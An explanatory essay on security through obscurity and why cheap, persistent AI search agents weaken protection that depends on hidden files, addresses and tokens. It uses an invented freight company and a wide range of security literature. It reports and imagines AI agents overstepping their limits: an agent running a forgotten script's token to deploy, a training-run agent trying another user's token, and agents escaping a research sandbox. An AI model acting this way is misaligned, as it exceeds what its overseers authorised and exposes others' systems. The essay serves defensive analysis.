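# Security through obscurity against persistent AI agents

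## What counts as protection by obscurity, and what is a search agent?

Security through obscurity is protection that works only as long as other people don't know something, such as where a file is, what address a page has, or how a device works inside. An everyday example is a house key hidden under a flowerpot. However good the lock is, anyone who looks under the pot can open the door.

Computer systems often rely on obscurity for protection. Organisations leave passwords in forgotten scripts, run administration pages at addresses that only a few colleagues know, and upload documents early without linking to them. Usually nothing bad happens, because few people look and most of them soon give up. AI agents, programs in which a language model takes one action after another towards a goal, can search for longer and at lower cost. Engineers were arguing about protection by obscurity before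 there were computers, and AI agents have given it new importance.

People use "security through obscurity" for two different practices, hiding how a system works and hiding where something is. MITRE's *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, an entry in a widely used public catalogue of software weaknesses, is mostly about hidden design. It describes a protection mechanism that an attacker can defeat just by knowing "its algorithms or key data". One example is a web form whose developer assumed that nobody would tamper with the fields the browser doesn't display. MITRE advises designers to ask whether knowing the code or design would be enough to break the mechanism.

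When a location is hidden, the design may be entirely ordinary. The attacker knows how web servers work and lacks only the address. Getting past a hidden design requires taking the program apart and understanding it, whereas a hidden location can be found by looking in enough places, which is why persistent searching threatens it directly. Once an attacker understands a hidden design, the protection fails in every copy of the product, while finding a hidden location exposes whatever is there. The two kinds can overlap, as with a cryptographic key buried in a program that customers install, which is another of MITRE's examples.

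### Three hiding places at one company

Take an invented freight company, Marlow Freight, which has hidden three things without giving it much thought.

In 2022 a Marlow engineer wrote a script, `deploy_old.sh`, that copied new versions of the company's website to its cloud provider. The script contains a cloud token, a long string that the provider accepts as proof that the sender may act for Marlow. The team has since moved to another script, but nobody deleted the old one or cancelled the token. The old script is among several thousand files in the company's code repository, which every developer can read. This is *placement*, which means leaving something sensitive where its owner expects nobody to look. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020), part of a separate catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists the usual places, which include files where users record their own passwords, credential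 stores shared by a group, configuration files, source code, backups and logs.

Marlow's staff manage customer accounts through an administration page on port 8447, at the path `/heron-42/`. (A port is a number that identifies a service on a networked machine.) Someone chose these instead of the standard port and `/admin` so that strangers wouldn't stumble on the page, and then decided it didn't need a login. This is an *obscure path*, meaning a file path, web address or port that someone chose to be unusual but that is still predictable enough to guess.

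The final category is the *unlinked resource*, a page or file that no public page links to but that anyone with the address can open. Marlow will publish its annual results on Thursday, and on Monday an assistant uploaded the report to the public web server as `/reports/results-2026.pdf`. No page links to it yet. The administration page has no public link either, so the categories overlap. The difference is that Marlow relies on an odd name to protect the administration page, while only the missing link protects the report, whose name is easy to predict from last year's `results-2025.pdf`.

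These cases are realistic. *Review Old Backup and Unreferenced Files for Sensitive Information*, a chapter in the testing guide from the web security nonprofit OWASP, warns of forgotten backup copies, scripts containing a username and password in plain text, and administration pages that work for any user who knows where they are. OWASP's *Failure to Restrict URL Access* had already observed in 2007 that a page's only protection is often that unauthorised users never see a link to it.

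### Why a hiding place is not a key

One objection is that a password is also just something other people don't know. If so, all security is obscurity, and there is little point in singling out Marlow's odd address.

The objection leaves out how many possibilities a searcher has to try. Suppose that whoever chose `/heron-42/` took a word from a list of 50,000 and added a two-digit number. That makes 5 million possible paths. There are also about 65,000 ports, but a searcher can find the open port first and then start on the paths, so the two numbers add rather than multiply. About 5,065,000 tries cover everything. A good key can't be found one part at a time like this, and it has far more possible values. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, guidance from the World Wide Web Consortium's architecture group, recommends at least 120 random bits for a web address meant to be unguessable.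 That is 2<sup>120</sup> possibilities, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup>. At a billion guesses a second, finding the right one would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> years on average, more than a billion times the age of the universe. Tennison contrasts this with addresses that end in a running number, which anyone can scan by counting upwards.

The list of likely places for a credential is short because people put credentials where programs look for them or where it was convenient at the time. MITRE records that one piece of malware, TeamPCP Cloud Stealer, checks more than 50 file paths where credentials tend to be, which is a very small number compared with 10<sup>36</sup>.

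A key is also easy to replace. If Marlow learns that a stranger has its cloud token, it can cancel the token and issue another that is just as strong. Moving the administration page to `/otter-17/` stops a visitor who knows only the old address, but the new address comes from the same 5 million, and the visitor now knows there is a page worth looking for. Once somebody has downloaded the report, Marlow has no similar remedy.

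An *unguessable link*, a web address containing a random string too long to guess, therefore counts as a key, although it looks like a hiding place. Anyone who has the address has access. Password-reset emails and document sharing by link both work this way. These links leak fairly easily, because software generally doesn't treat addresses as secret, and browsers and servers record them in histories and logs. Tennison therefore wants owners to be able to revoke a leaked link.

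Placement is deceptively risky because it puts a strong key in a weak hiding place. Nobody will guess Marlow's cloud token, but anyone who finds `deploy_old.sh` can read it there, so the token is only as safe as the script is hard to find.

### Credentials and access control

The token is a *credential*, meaning a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of the right to act. The US standards agency NIST quotes an older and broader sense, "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority", which is useful because it separates the evidence from the right, and a person can have either without the other. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, defines as tokens that any holder can use in the same way, without further proof of identity. The cloud provider cannot tell from such a token whether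 the sender is Marlow's engineer or someone who came across the script.

The same standard lets tokens expire, and one of its sample tokens lasts one hour. A server should reject a token that has expired or that its owner has revoked. If Marlow's token had lasted an hour, the script would have been harmless by the same afternoon in 2022.

*Access control* means that the system checks, at each request, whether the requester is allowed to do what they are asking to do. A common definition in NIST's glossary is "the process of granting or denying specific requests". If Marlow put a proper login on its administration page, the system would refuse a stranger even if they had the right port and path.

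This gives a simple way to tell what actually protects a page. If Marlow printed the address of its administration page on its home page, very little would change as long as the page required a login. If it didn't, every visitor could now edit customer accounts, because the secrecy of the address had been the only protection.

### How an agent works

For years, people in computing often used the word "agent" to mean different things. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) A tool is an action the surrounding software lets the model take, such as running a command, reading a file or fetching a web page.

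Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop in the documentation for its agent-building kit. The model receives a task and a list of tools, then outputs a request to use one or more of them. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action based on everything so far. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool request. In the documentation's example, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. A larger job can involve dozens of such actions.

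According to Anthropic, when the software blocks an action, the model receives a rejection message as the action's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but without a cap the loop runs until the model finishes on its own.

Suppose a Marlow developer asks an agent to correct a price on the live website. The agent edits the page and runs the current deployment command, but the cloud provider refuses because the agent's own credential doesn't allow changes to the live site. The agent could stop there and report the problem. Or it could search the repository for "deploy" to see how earlier deployments worked, as a conscientious new colleague might. The search finds `deploy_old.sh`. The agent opens it, sees the token, and runs the script, which updates the price on the live site. No single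 step looks like an attack, and the agent never set out to find a secret.

Any agent that can list files, search text or request web addresses can serve as a search agent, and tools for these tasks are among the most common that developers give agents. Developers can also approve tools in advance, so that the agent can use them without asking a person each time. The documentation's example of such a list has three tools, which read files, find files by name and search their text.

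### Two kinds of searcher

The developer at Marlow had approved the agent's work on the website, but not its use of a token from 2022 that permits changes to the live site. *Scope* means the systems, data and actions that the person who set a task meant the agent to use. Jones and Hardt use the word in a narrower technical sense, for the list of permissions that come with a token. At Marlow, the token's permissions went beyond what the developer meant the agent to use. Engineers try to keep this gap small through *least privilege*, which means giving each user or program only the permissions that its task needs.

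One of the two searchers that matter here is an authorised agent that strays outside its scope. OpenAI describes a case from May 2026 in which an agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. The agent searched public sources, failed to find the file, and guessed that the exercise might come from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Although nobody had asked it to break into anything, it then tried to get the file with another user's access token, which was already public.

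The other searcher is an outsider who chooses a target and uses agents to attack it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE lists the campaign among its examples of credential theft from files because the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract authentication certificates from configuration files on the systems they had entered. Such misuse has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes cyber operations among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

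An outsider's agents can try Marlow's administration page and its unpublished report from the internet straight away, but they cannot read `deploy_old.sh` until they obtain the repository. Marlow has given the authorised agent access to the repository from the start, so it cannot rely on keeping that agent out. The authorised agent's searching also looks like ordinary work, because most of it is ordinary work.

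The same agent can be authorised on one organisation's systems and an outsider to another. OpenAI's agent was an authorised program on OpenAI's machines, but to Hugging Face it was an outsider with somebody else's token.

Much of the evidence about straying agents comes from tests, and it often refers to sandboxes and capture-the-flag exercises. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. NIST's *Sandbox* describes a "restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps software away from every resource it has no authorisation to use. In practice the isolation tends to have openings because the work needs them. OpenAI's research sandboxes let agents install software packages through an internal service, and in July 2026 agents reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in that service. A *capture-the-flag exercise* is a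 hacking test in which the player must find a secret string, the flag, hidden on a target machine. Finding the flag proves that the player broke in only if nobody has left a copy somewhere easier to reach.

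## What have security engineers argued about obscurity?

The argument about obscurity is older than computers and began with military codes. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The most famous is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was criticizing the French army's code dictionary, a book for turning words and phrases into numbers or groups of letters.

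Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the physical part of a system (the tables, dictionaries and machines that every user needs). The key is separate. It should be short enough to remember without notes, and its users should be able to change it whenever they like. Kerckhoffs worried less about treachery than about the number of copies. If too many officers carry the secret, the enemy can capture it in any battle one of them fights in. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help Spanish forces retake Lerida and Mequinenza.

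Kerckhoffs accepted that a few people exchanging letters for a short while could rely on ingenious secret methods, but he thought an army needed a system that many commanders could share indefinitely. Some experts argued that even an army could use a cipher that takes only three or four hours to break, because battlefield orders matter for no longer than that. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. The same issue arises at Marlow Freight. Its annual report needs to stay hidden only until Thursday, but the cloud token in `deploy_old.sh` still works and has had to stay hidden since 2022.

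Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, adopted Kerckhoffs's requirement in his mathematical analysis of ciphers, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used" and lacks only the key. He expected readers to find this unrealistic, and his simplest answer was that a designer has to expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

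Shannon also offered a way to measure how much obscurity helps, which is to count the choice of cipher type as part of the key. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys. If the enemy doesn't know which of three types of cipher produced a message, and each type has that many keys, they have to search three sets of keys instead of one. This is a real but small gain, since adding a single random letter to a password makes the search 26 times longer.

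Shannon's theory excludes methods that hide the existence of a message, such as invisible ink or burying the message in an innocent text. He called this kind of secrecy "primarily a psychological problem". Marlow's forgotten script and unlinked report belong in this category. They stay safe as long as nobody thinks to look or nobody bothers to, and the mathematics of ciphers can't be used to calculate how long that will last.

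In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, applied the idea to computer systems in general. Their paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight design principles, including open design: "The design should not be secret." They argued that protection should depend on keys and passwords, which are easier to guard than a design. Outsiders can then review the design without weakening the protection, and sceptical users can check that the system is good enough. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

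MITRE cites Saltzer and Schroeder in its catalogue entry on obscurity and gives an example from TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. Each computer picks a starting number for a connection, and an outsider who can guess that number can insert forged messages. Many versions of the TCP software chose guessable numbers. Choosing them at random fixes this, because the number then works like a key.

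All these authors object to *relying* on obscurity. Kerckhoffs didn't ask the army to give its cipher machines to the enemy, and his argument doesn't require Marlow to publish its port number. The system just has to remain safe if the enemy finds out. Saltzer and Schroeder come closest to demanding publication, but mainly so that other people can check the design. MITRE says obscurity "can be one small part of defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, but considers it a significant risk when it is the main protection.

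### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

Publishing a system's design helps both defenders and attackers find its flaws. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that these two effects cancel out under ideal conditions. He used "open" and "closed" broadly, for systems whose flaws are easier or harder to find, whatever the reason.

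His model comes from software testing. Testers find the most obvious bugs first. One might show up after ten minutes, and the next might take 42. After *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance that the next test exposes a security failure is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore halves the failure rate.

Suppose defenders test an open system for 10,000 hours, and an attacker then needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw they missed. If the system is closed instead, so that every flaw is five times harder to find, the defenders find only as many flaws in 10,000 hours as they would have found in 2,000 hours on the open system. An attacker with full access would then need about 2,000 hours to find a remaining flaw. But the attacker is also five times slower on the closed system, and so still needs about 10,000 hours.

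A company could try to get the benefits of both open and closed source by letting its own staff test with the source code and keeping the code from everyone else. Anderson expected this to help only briefly. A few dozen employees might test for months, but tens of thousands of outside users then try the product without the code, and their combined testing soon outweighs the early advantage.

Some readers took the theorem to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, replied that the theorem is useful for showing which conditions matter. The theorem holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and follow the same distribution, people find them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found.

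Real systems break these conditions in several ways. For example, finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and repairs are slow. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them, and one company spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

Flaws can also be related. For about twenty years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors whose design was fairly obscure. Some of the manuals were online, but few people outside the industry paid attention to them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept people from looking for the weaknesses, so they were discovered close together.

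Anderson's most worrying case is a system with many rare flaws, such as a million bugs that would each take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, and will find one after about a thousand hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about a thousand bugs, and so has roughly a 0.1 percent chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses.

Hidden locations break the symmetry in another way. In Anderson's model, obscurity also slows the defenders' testing. Nobody at Marlow is looking for old tokens, so hiding one slows only the attackers. That is a real advantage while few attackers search. But the token doesn't get safer with time, as tested software does, because nobody at Marlow will find it and cancel it.

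### When secrecy works

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to reconcile the computer experts' saying that there is no security through obscurity with the military saying that loose lips sink ships. He compared how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. If the code of a widely used program is published, attackers may learn little that they couldn't work out themselves, and many users can find and fix mistakes. Publishing the date of a military landing, however, helps the enemy a great deal and hardly anyone else.

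Swire then argued that the effectiveness of a hidden defence depends on how well it stops a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell each other, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. A hidden tripwire may catch the only burglar who ever comes, but people looking for a hidden web address can try thousands of guesses, learn from every error message and post the answer online. Swire concluded that secrecy usually works less well in computing than in physical security because attacks there take little effort to repeat, though he saw this as a difference of degree.

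When Swire announced the work on a security mailing list, in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity replied that it was "simply wrong" to deny any necessary difference between computer and physical security. He asked, "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" People notice a missing chair, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. This is a good point, though it fits quite easily into Swire's model, because a defender who doesn't know that someone has found the hiding place has no reason to change it.

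Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats competition as a motive separate from security, because a firm may keep its methods secret to stay ahead of rivals or publish them to attract more business. A firm's decision to keep its design secret is therefore weak evidence that secrecy makes it safer.

Dusko Pavlovic's *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) used game theory to challenge Kerckhoffs more directly. In poker, players keep their habits and appetite for risk secret as well as their cards. Kerckhoffs and Shannon treated only the keys, which correspond to the cards, as secret. Pavlovic argued that defenders can improve their odds by studying how an attacker behaves and revealing little about their own behavior.

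Pavlovic illustrated this with a game in which two players push against each other's borders. A defender who only pushes back where the attacker strikes loses ground, because the attacker can see where the defence is weakest. The defender wins in the long run by giving up a little territory as bait and watching the attacker's moves. This supports watching attackers more than it supports hiding from them. Pavlovic calls the game a toy model and points out that its attacker takes every bait.

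His everyday examples of hiding are more persuasive. A child-proof lock usually has no key and works because toddlers don't understand the mechanism. Film companies encrypted DVDs, but every disc had to contain its key or no player could show the film, so the copy protection depended on people not knowing where to find it. This stopped most users but not skilled ones, and the industry had to keep adding obstacles or going to court.

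Pavlovic also pointed out that an attack can be quick to run but very hard to invent. He imagined a cipher that an attacker could break only by first proving that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science with a million-dollar prize. Such a cipher could protect a million dollars even if the attack took seconds, because the proof would be worth as much as the money. He left open whether anyone could build useful systems this way. If someone found the attack, everyone else could copy it.

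Another game-theoretic analysis, Park and Park's *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), supports the opposite view. It models hackers who choose which systems to examine. Well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find, while malicious ones exploit or sell them, which usually pays much better. Obscurity makes a system harder to examine.

Suppose examining a closed system takes $5,000 worth of work, and each hacker has a one-in-five chance of being the first to find a flaw. An honest researcher who would earn $10,000 from a discovery can expect only $2,000 on average, so the work isn't worth doing. A criminal who would make $100,000 can expect $20,000 and still has reason to look. The cost therefore deters mostly the people the owner would want examining the system. Park and Park prove that, when there are enough hackers, criminals are more likely to find a flaw first in a closed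 system than in an open one.

A closed system also attracts fewer hackers overall, which matters because a system that nobody examines won't be attacked. Park and Park argue that the number of hackers needn't be large, because if five examine a system on average, the chance that none does is below 1 percent. They assume, however, that at least some honest researchers can examine open systems at no cost. They also expect AI to strengthen their conclusion if it makes attacks cheaper to carry out, or if repairs fall so far behind that honest researchers lose interest in reporting flaws.

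Their model suits a widely used program better than Marlow's old script. Honest researchers might examine a popular operating system for the prestige, but few would search one freight company's repository, so Marlow would gain nothing by publishing the script with the token in it. Its own staff should look for such tokens and cancel them.

### Obscurity as an extra layer

The most common practical defence of obscurity is the more modest claim that it is useful as one layer of security. MITRE accepts it as a layer because it "can create more work for an attacker". Suppose Marlow puts a proper login on its administration page but keeps the unusual port and path. Programs that try stolen passwords at `/admin` on every website they can reach will miss it. If someone announces a flaw in the login software, attackers will probably start with the usual addresses, which may give Marlow a few days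 to install the fix. Such a delay can be valuable. Anderson noted in the early 2000s that most network attacks used published flaws for which a fix already existed.

The danger is that owners will neglect other layers of security because they have this one. Park and Park quote the security writer Bruce Schneier, who recalled in 2004 that software companies had once denied their bugs and not bothered to fix them, "believing in the security of secrecy". Marlow's staff made the same mistake with their administration page. Owners should treat any time they gain from an odd address as a bonus.

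### Practical obscurity

Privacy lawyers have viewed obscurity more favourably, largely because of a 1989 US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A journalist and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts with help from a corrupt congressman. The FBI held summaries of criminal records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. Local courts and police stations had already made much of the information in them public.

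The Court nevertheless let the FBI keep the rap sheet private. Justice Stevens wrote that there was a "vast difference" between records someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country and a computerised summary in one place. He called the protection that comes from records being scattered "practical obscurity". Even if every fact was public, a person could still have a privacy interest in nobody compiling them.

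Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman extended this idea to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013). They call information obscure if it lacks something people need to find or understand it. They name four ways this can happen: search engines can't find the information, a password or similar barrier blocks access, it doesn't identify the person concerned, or readers lack the context to make sense of it. A family blog that is written under a nickname and not listed by any search engine is obscure in two of these ways, even though anyone with the address can read it.

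Hartzog and Stutzman argue that internet users depend heavily on obscurity for protection and that courts are wrong to treat everything online as equally public. They want judges to treat obscurity as a matter of degree. For example, a court could order a website to hide a page from search engines instead of deleting it, or people could promise to keep information about as obscure as they found it.

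Practical obscurity reduces the number of people who find something, so it helps most when the harm grows with that number. That makes it reasonable for privacy but poorly suited to credentials. The family keeps most of its privacy if three strangers find its blog instead of three million, but a single stranger who finds Marlow's cloud token may be able to take over the website.

All these defences assume that searching takes enough effort to matter. The journalist would have had to visit many courthouses, a thief has to work out how a DVD hides its key, and an attacker who gets no answer at `/admin` has to decide whether to keep looking. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed the idea of a "work factor" from physical security, which means comparing the effort needed to get past a protection with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities. They thought that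 might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through all of them in less than half a second. They also warned that it is very hard to estimate how long other attacks will take, such as searching for a mistake in the software.

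## Why does hiding something deter people, and what changes when searching is cheap?

Hiding something deters a searcher when looking for it would take more effort than it is worth. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor applied to hidden locations, where it is fairly simple to calculate. Mathematicians have studied this kind of search problem since at least the 1950s, usually with boxes rather than files as the places to search.

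### What a search costs

Suppose an item is equally likely to be in any of *N* places, and each look takes effort *c*. Checking the places one by one takes *c* if the item is in the first, 2*c* if it is in the second, and so on up to *Nc*. The average is *c*(*N* + 1)/2, so finding something in one of nine drawers takes five looks on average. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, shows that a hider can't raise this average by choosing the place cleverly, because if the searcher checks in random order, the average is the same for every place.

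In this example, which uses invented figures, Marlow Freight's repository holds 10,000 files, and one of them contains a working cloud token. If a person's time costs $50 an hour and they spend 30 seconds on each file, checking each file costs about 42 cents. Finding the token takes about 42 hours on average and costs about $2,100.

Language models process text in small pieces, also called tokens, and AI companies charge by the million. If Marlow's files average 1,000 text tokens (roughly 750 words), the whole repository comes to 10 million. In autumn 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million for input to its mid-priced model, GPT-6 Sol, so reading every file would cost $20. It would cost $100 with GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model on OpenAI's price list, and $1 with the small GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the company's top public model at $8 per million.

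| Reader | One look | All 10,000 files | Average, stopping at the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at $50 an hour | 42 cents | $4,167 | $2,084 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 cent | $100 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8 cents | $80 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 cents | $20 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.01 cents | $1 | 50 cents |

The real bill would be higher because an agent reads in turns, and every turn sends the whole conversation to the model again, as Oz explains in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs*. If the agent opens ten files a turn and starts a new conversation after ten turns, the first ten files go through the model ten times, the next ten go through nine times, and so on. Reading the whole repository this way would take 55 million text tokens, or $110 with GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI charges a quarter more than the normal price to store text for reuse but only a tenth of the normal price to reuse it, which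 brings the total down to about $34.

A plain text search costs practically nothing, far less than any of this. An ordinary command can search 10,000 files for the word "token" within seconds. If 300 files contain it, GPT-6 Sol can read them all for 60 cents. An agent that can both search and read therefore has little reason to read every file.

### When a searcher gives up

A simple rule for searching is to keep looking as long as the chance that the next look succeeds, multiplied by the item's value, exceeds the cost of that look.

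This doesn't yet explain why people give up. If the token is certainly somewhere among 10,000 equally likely files, the first look has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. After 9,000 failures the chance is 1 in 1,000, so anyone who had good reason to start should have even more reason to continue. The rule is also too cautious here. Under it, a person should start only if the token is worth more than $4,167, although the whole search costs only half that on average. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) gives the general principle, which is to stop once the payoff from stopping is at least as high as the best expected payoff from continuing, counting all later looks.

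People give up because they try the most promising places first and aren't sure that there is anything to find. The best order, which Lidbetter credits to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957, ranks places from highest to lowest by the probability that the item is there divided by the time it takes to search. If places A and B are next to each other in the order, searching A first wastes A's search time whenever the item is in B, and searching B first wastes B's search time whenever it is in A. A should therefore come first if its probability divided by its search time is higher.

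Suppose a searcher would value a working token at $2,000 and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of one among the 200 files in Marlow's scripts folder, a 20 percent chance of one among the other 9,800 files, and a 50 percent chance that there isn't one. The first look in the scripts folder has a 1 in 667 chance of finding the token, so it is worth $3, and it costs 42 cents of a person's time. If all 200 files turn out to be useless, the chance that there is a token falls to 29 percent, spread over 9,800 files, so the next look is worth about 6 cents. That is less than a look costs a person, who should stop, but more than the fifth of a cent it costs an agent, which should continue.

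Taking the whole remaining search into account, a person should continue only if the token is worth more than about $12,000, while the threshold for the agent is about $59. Hiding used to protect anything worth between those two amounts reasonably well, but it no longer does.

Pan, in *Security by Obscurity and the Agent Reading Your Wiki*, calls this kind of protection a "time tax" on the attacker. Like a tax, it deters people who barely want what is hidden but not those who want it badly enough, which is why obscurity never protected anything really valuable from a determined thief. Its effect also depends on how much the searcher's time costs. In the example, the rest of the search would cost a person about $3,500 on average and the agent about $17.

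The effort of searching also used to deter Marlow's own staff. Nobody there was going to spend two weeks reading old scripts to find one forgotten token. Now they could have an agent do it for about $20.

### Four changes

Compared with people, agents need less effort to check each place, guess better where to look, give up later, and can run in large numbers at once. These advantages have different causes, and some are much better established than others.

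The price of having a model read text is still falling. OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1.00 to $0.20 per million text tokens on July 30, 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. GPT-6 Luna was then priced at $0.10.

AI agents save less money when the work takes more skill than reading. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of the study's own agent, ARTEMIS, cost $18 an hour and a stronger version cost $59, compared with about $60 for a professional. In Marlow's repository, the agent is about 200 times cheaper than the person because the job consists of opening and reading files.

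Cheaper searches can also make smaller targets worth searching. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a way in. When that cost is high, attackers concentrate on software with millions of users. Carlini and colleagues gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions that had fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54 of them, of which 19 were real and three were severe. The run cost $270, which they still considered too expensive for an attacker in 2025. The experiment looked for software flaws rather than hidden files, but a small freight company, like those extensions, has been relying on attackers not finding it worth the effort to search.

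Knowing roughly where to look can save a searcher more than checking each file with little effort. If a note narrows Marlow's 10,000 files to 20, the average search falls from about 5,000 looks to about ten. This nearly 500-fold saving is larger than the saving from replacing the person with the agent.

Companies produce such notes all the time. Pan describes a company where an internal service that can issue refunds has been safe for ten years because nobody outside the original team would guess its address. Then a colleague connects an agent to the company wiki to answer newcomers' questions. When a junior engineer asks how refunds work, the agent combines a forgotten diagram from 2018, a pasted chat log and a half-written incident report into a full description of the service, including an example request. Pan presents this as a scenario and gives no data on how often it happens, but agents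 routinely do each of these steps.

Marlow's administration page has the same weakness. Guessing `/heron-42/` may take millions of attempts, but an agent that finds the address in a welcome guide for new staff needs only one attempt. Old pages matter as much as new ones because, as Pan notes, the agent still receives a page that nobody has opened for years as soon as the page's words match a question.

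**Agents are likely to give up later.** The calculation above gives one reason to expect agents to search for longer. Another is that someone else pays for an agent's search. A person who has spent an afternoon looking for a way to change one price on a website will usually decide that it isn't worth it, but an agent doesn't have that reason to stop. There is separate evidence on how persistent agents are when something blocks them.

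Lin and colleagues found that one AI agent, ARTEMIS, persisted where people gave up, while another stopped early. Six of the ten professionals found a weakness in a server's remote-management page. An older server had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open the page, and the professionals gave up on it. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in by using a command-line tool with the certificate check switched off. OpenAI's Codex, working on the same network, stopped after less than 20 minutes, reporting that it had finished, while the professionals submitted findings throughout their allotted time. ARTEMIS kept going because its designers had built it to summarise its progress, clear its memory and resume.

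Those were 2025 models. Anthropic now says that Claude Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days.

Persistence doesn't guarantee success, for people or for agents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests web search with 335 difficult questions about recent and little-known facts. People had to search for at least two hours before giving up, and they solved 31 percent of the questions. The 11 AI models scored between 28 and 43 percent.

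An attacker can run many agents at once. If each run has a 1 percent chance of finding the item, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent. With 1,000 runs, it is over 99.99 percent. A defender who watches one agent fail 50 times could easily conclude that the hiding place is safe.

Many agents can also divide the files among themselves. This doesn't save money, but it shortens a week's search to an hour, which matters when the secret will soon be public, as with an annual report due out on Thursday. In the university test, ARTEMIS never had more than eight helpers working at once. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand.

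### Where the calculation fails

Runs of the same model are not independent. Suppose a model never finds anything in half of all hiding places, and has a 2 percent chance per run of finding something in the other half. The average chance per run is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of 100 runs succeeds is only 43 percent, and more runs cannot raise it above 50 percent.

This is probably closer to reality than full independence. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the origins of agents' search queries, using a fixed collection of documents, and more than half began with the model's own ideas rather than anything it had found. After a failed search, agents often rephrased the query. A hundred copies of one model will tend to have the same ideas and rephrase them in similar ways. People vary more. In Lin and colleagues' study, most of the professionals found the same two weaknesses, but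 most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two people. An attacker could get some of that variety by mixing models.

The calculation also assumes that a searcher who looks in the right place will recognise the item. If each look has only a probability *q* of detecting it, Lidbetter's formula for the average number of looks becomes *N*/*q* − (*N* − 1)/2. With *q* at one half, Marlow's 5,000 looks become 15,000. That would cost about $30 with GPT-6 Sol, so it hardly matters if a second look is as likely to succeed as the first. But a model that has misread a file once may well misread it again. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents made use of helpful evidence less than a third of the time after retrieving it. (The agents in that study used models from spring 2026 or earlier, and search has improved since. On one search test Fable 5.2 scored 82 percent, against 69 percent for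 Fable 5.1.)

Memory is another limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a maximum input of 922,000 text tokens, so the model would need at least 11 loads to read all of Marlow's repository. If an account name is in the second load and the matching password is in the ninth, the agent can connect them only if it wrote the name down. *LiveBrowseComp* allowed its agents 256,000 text tokens and 250 steps, with no summarising.

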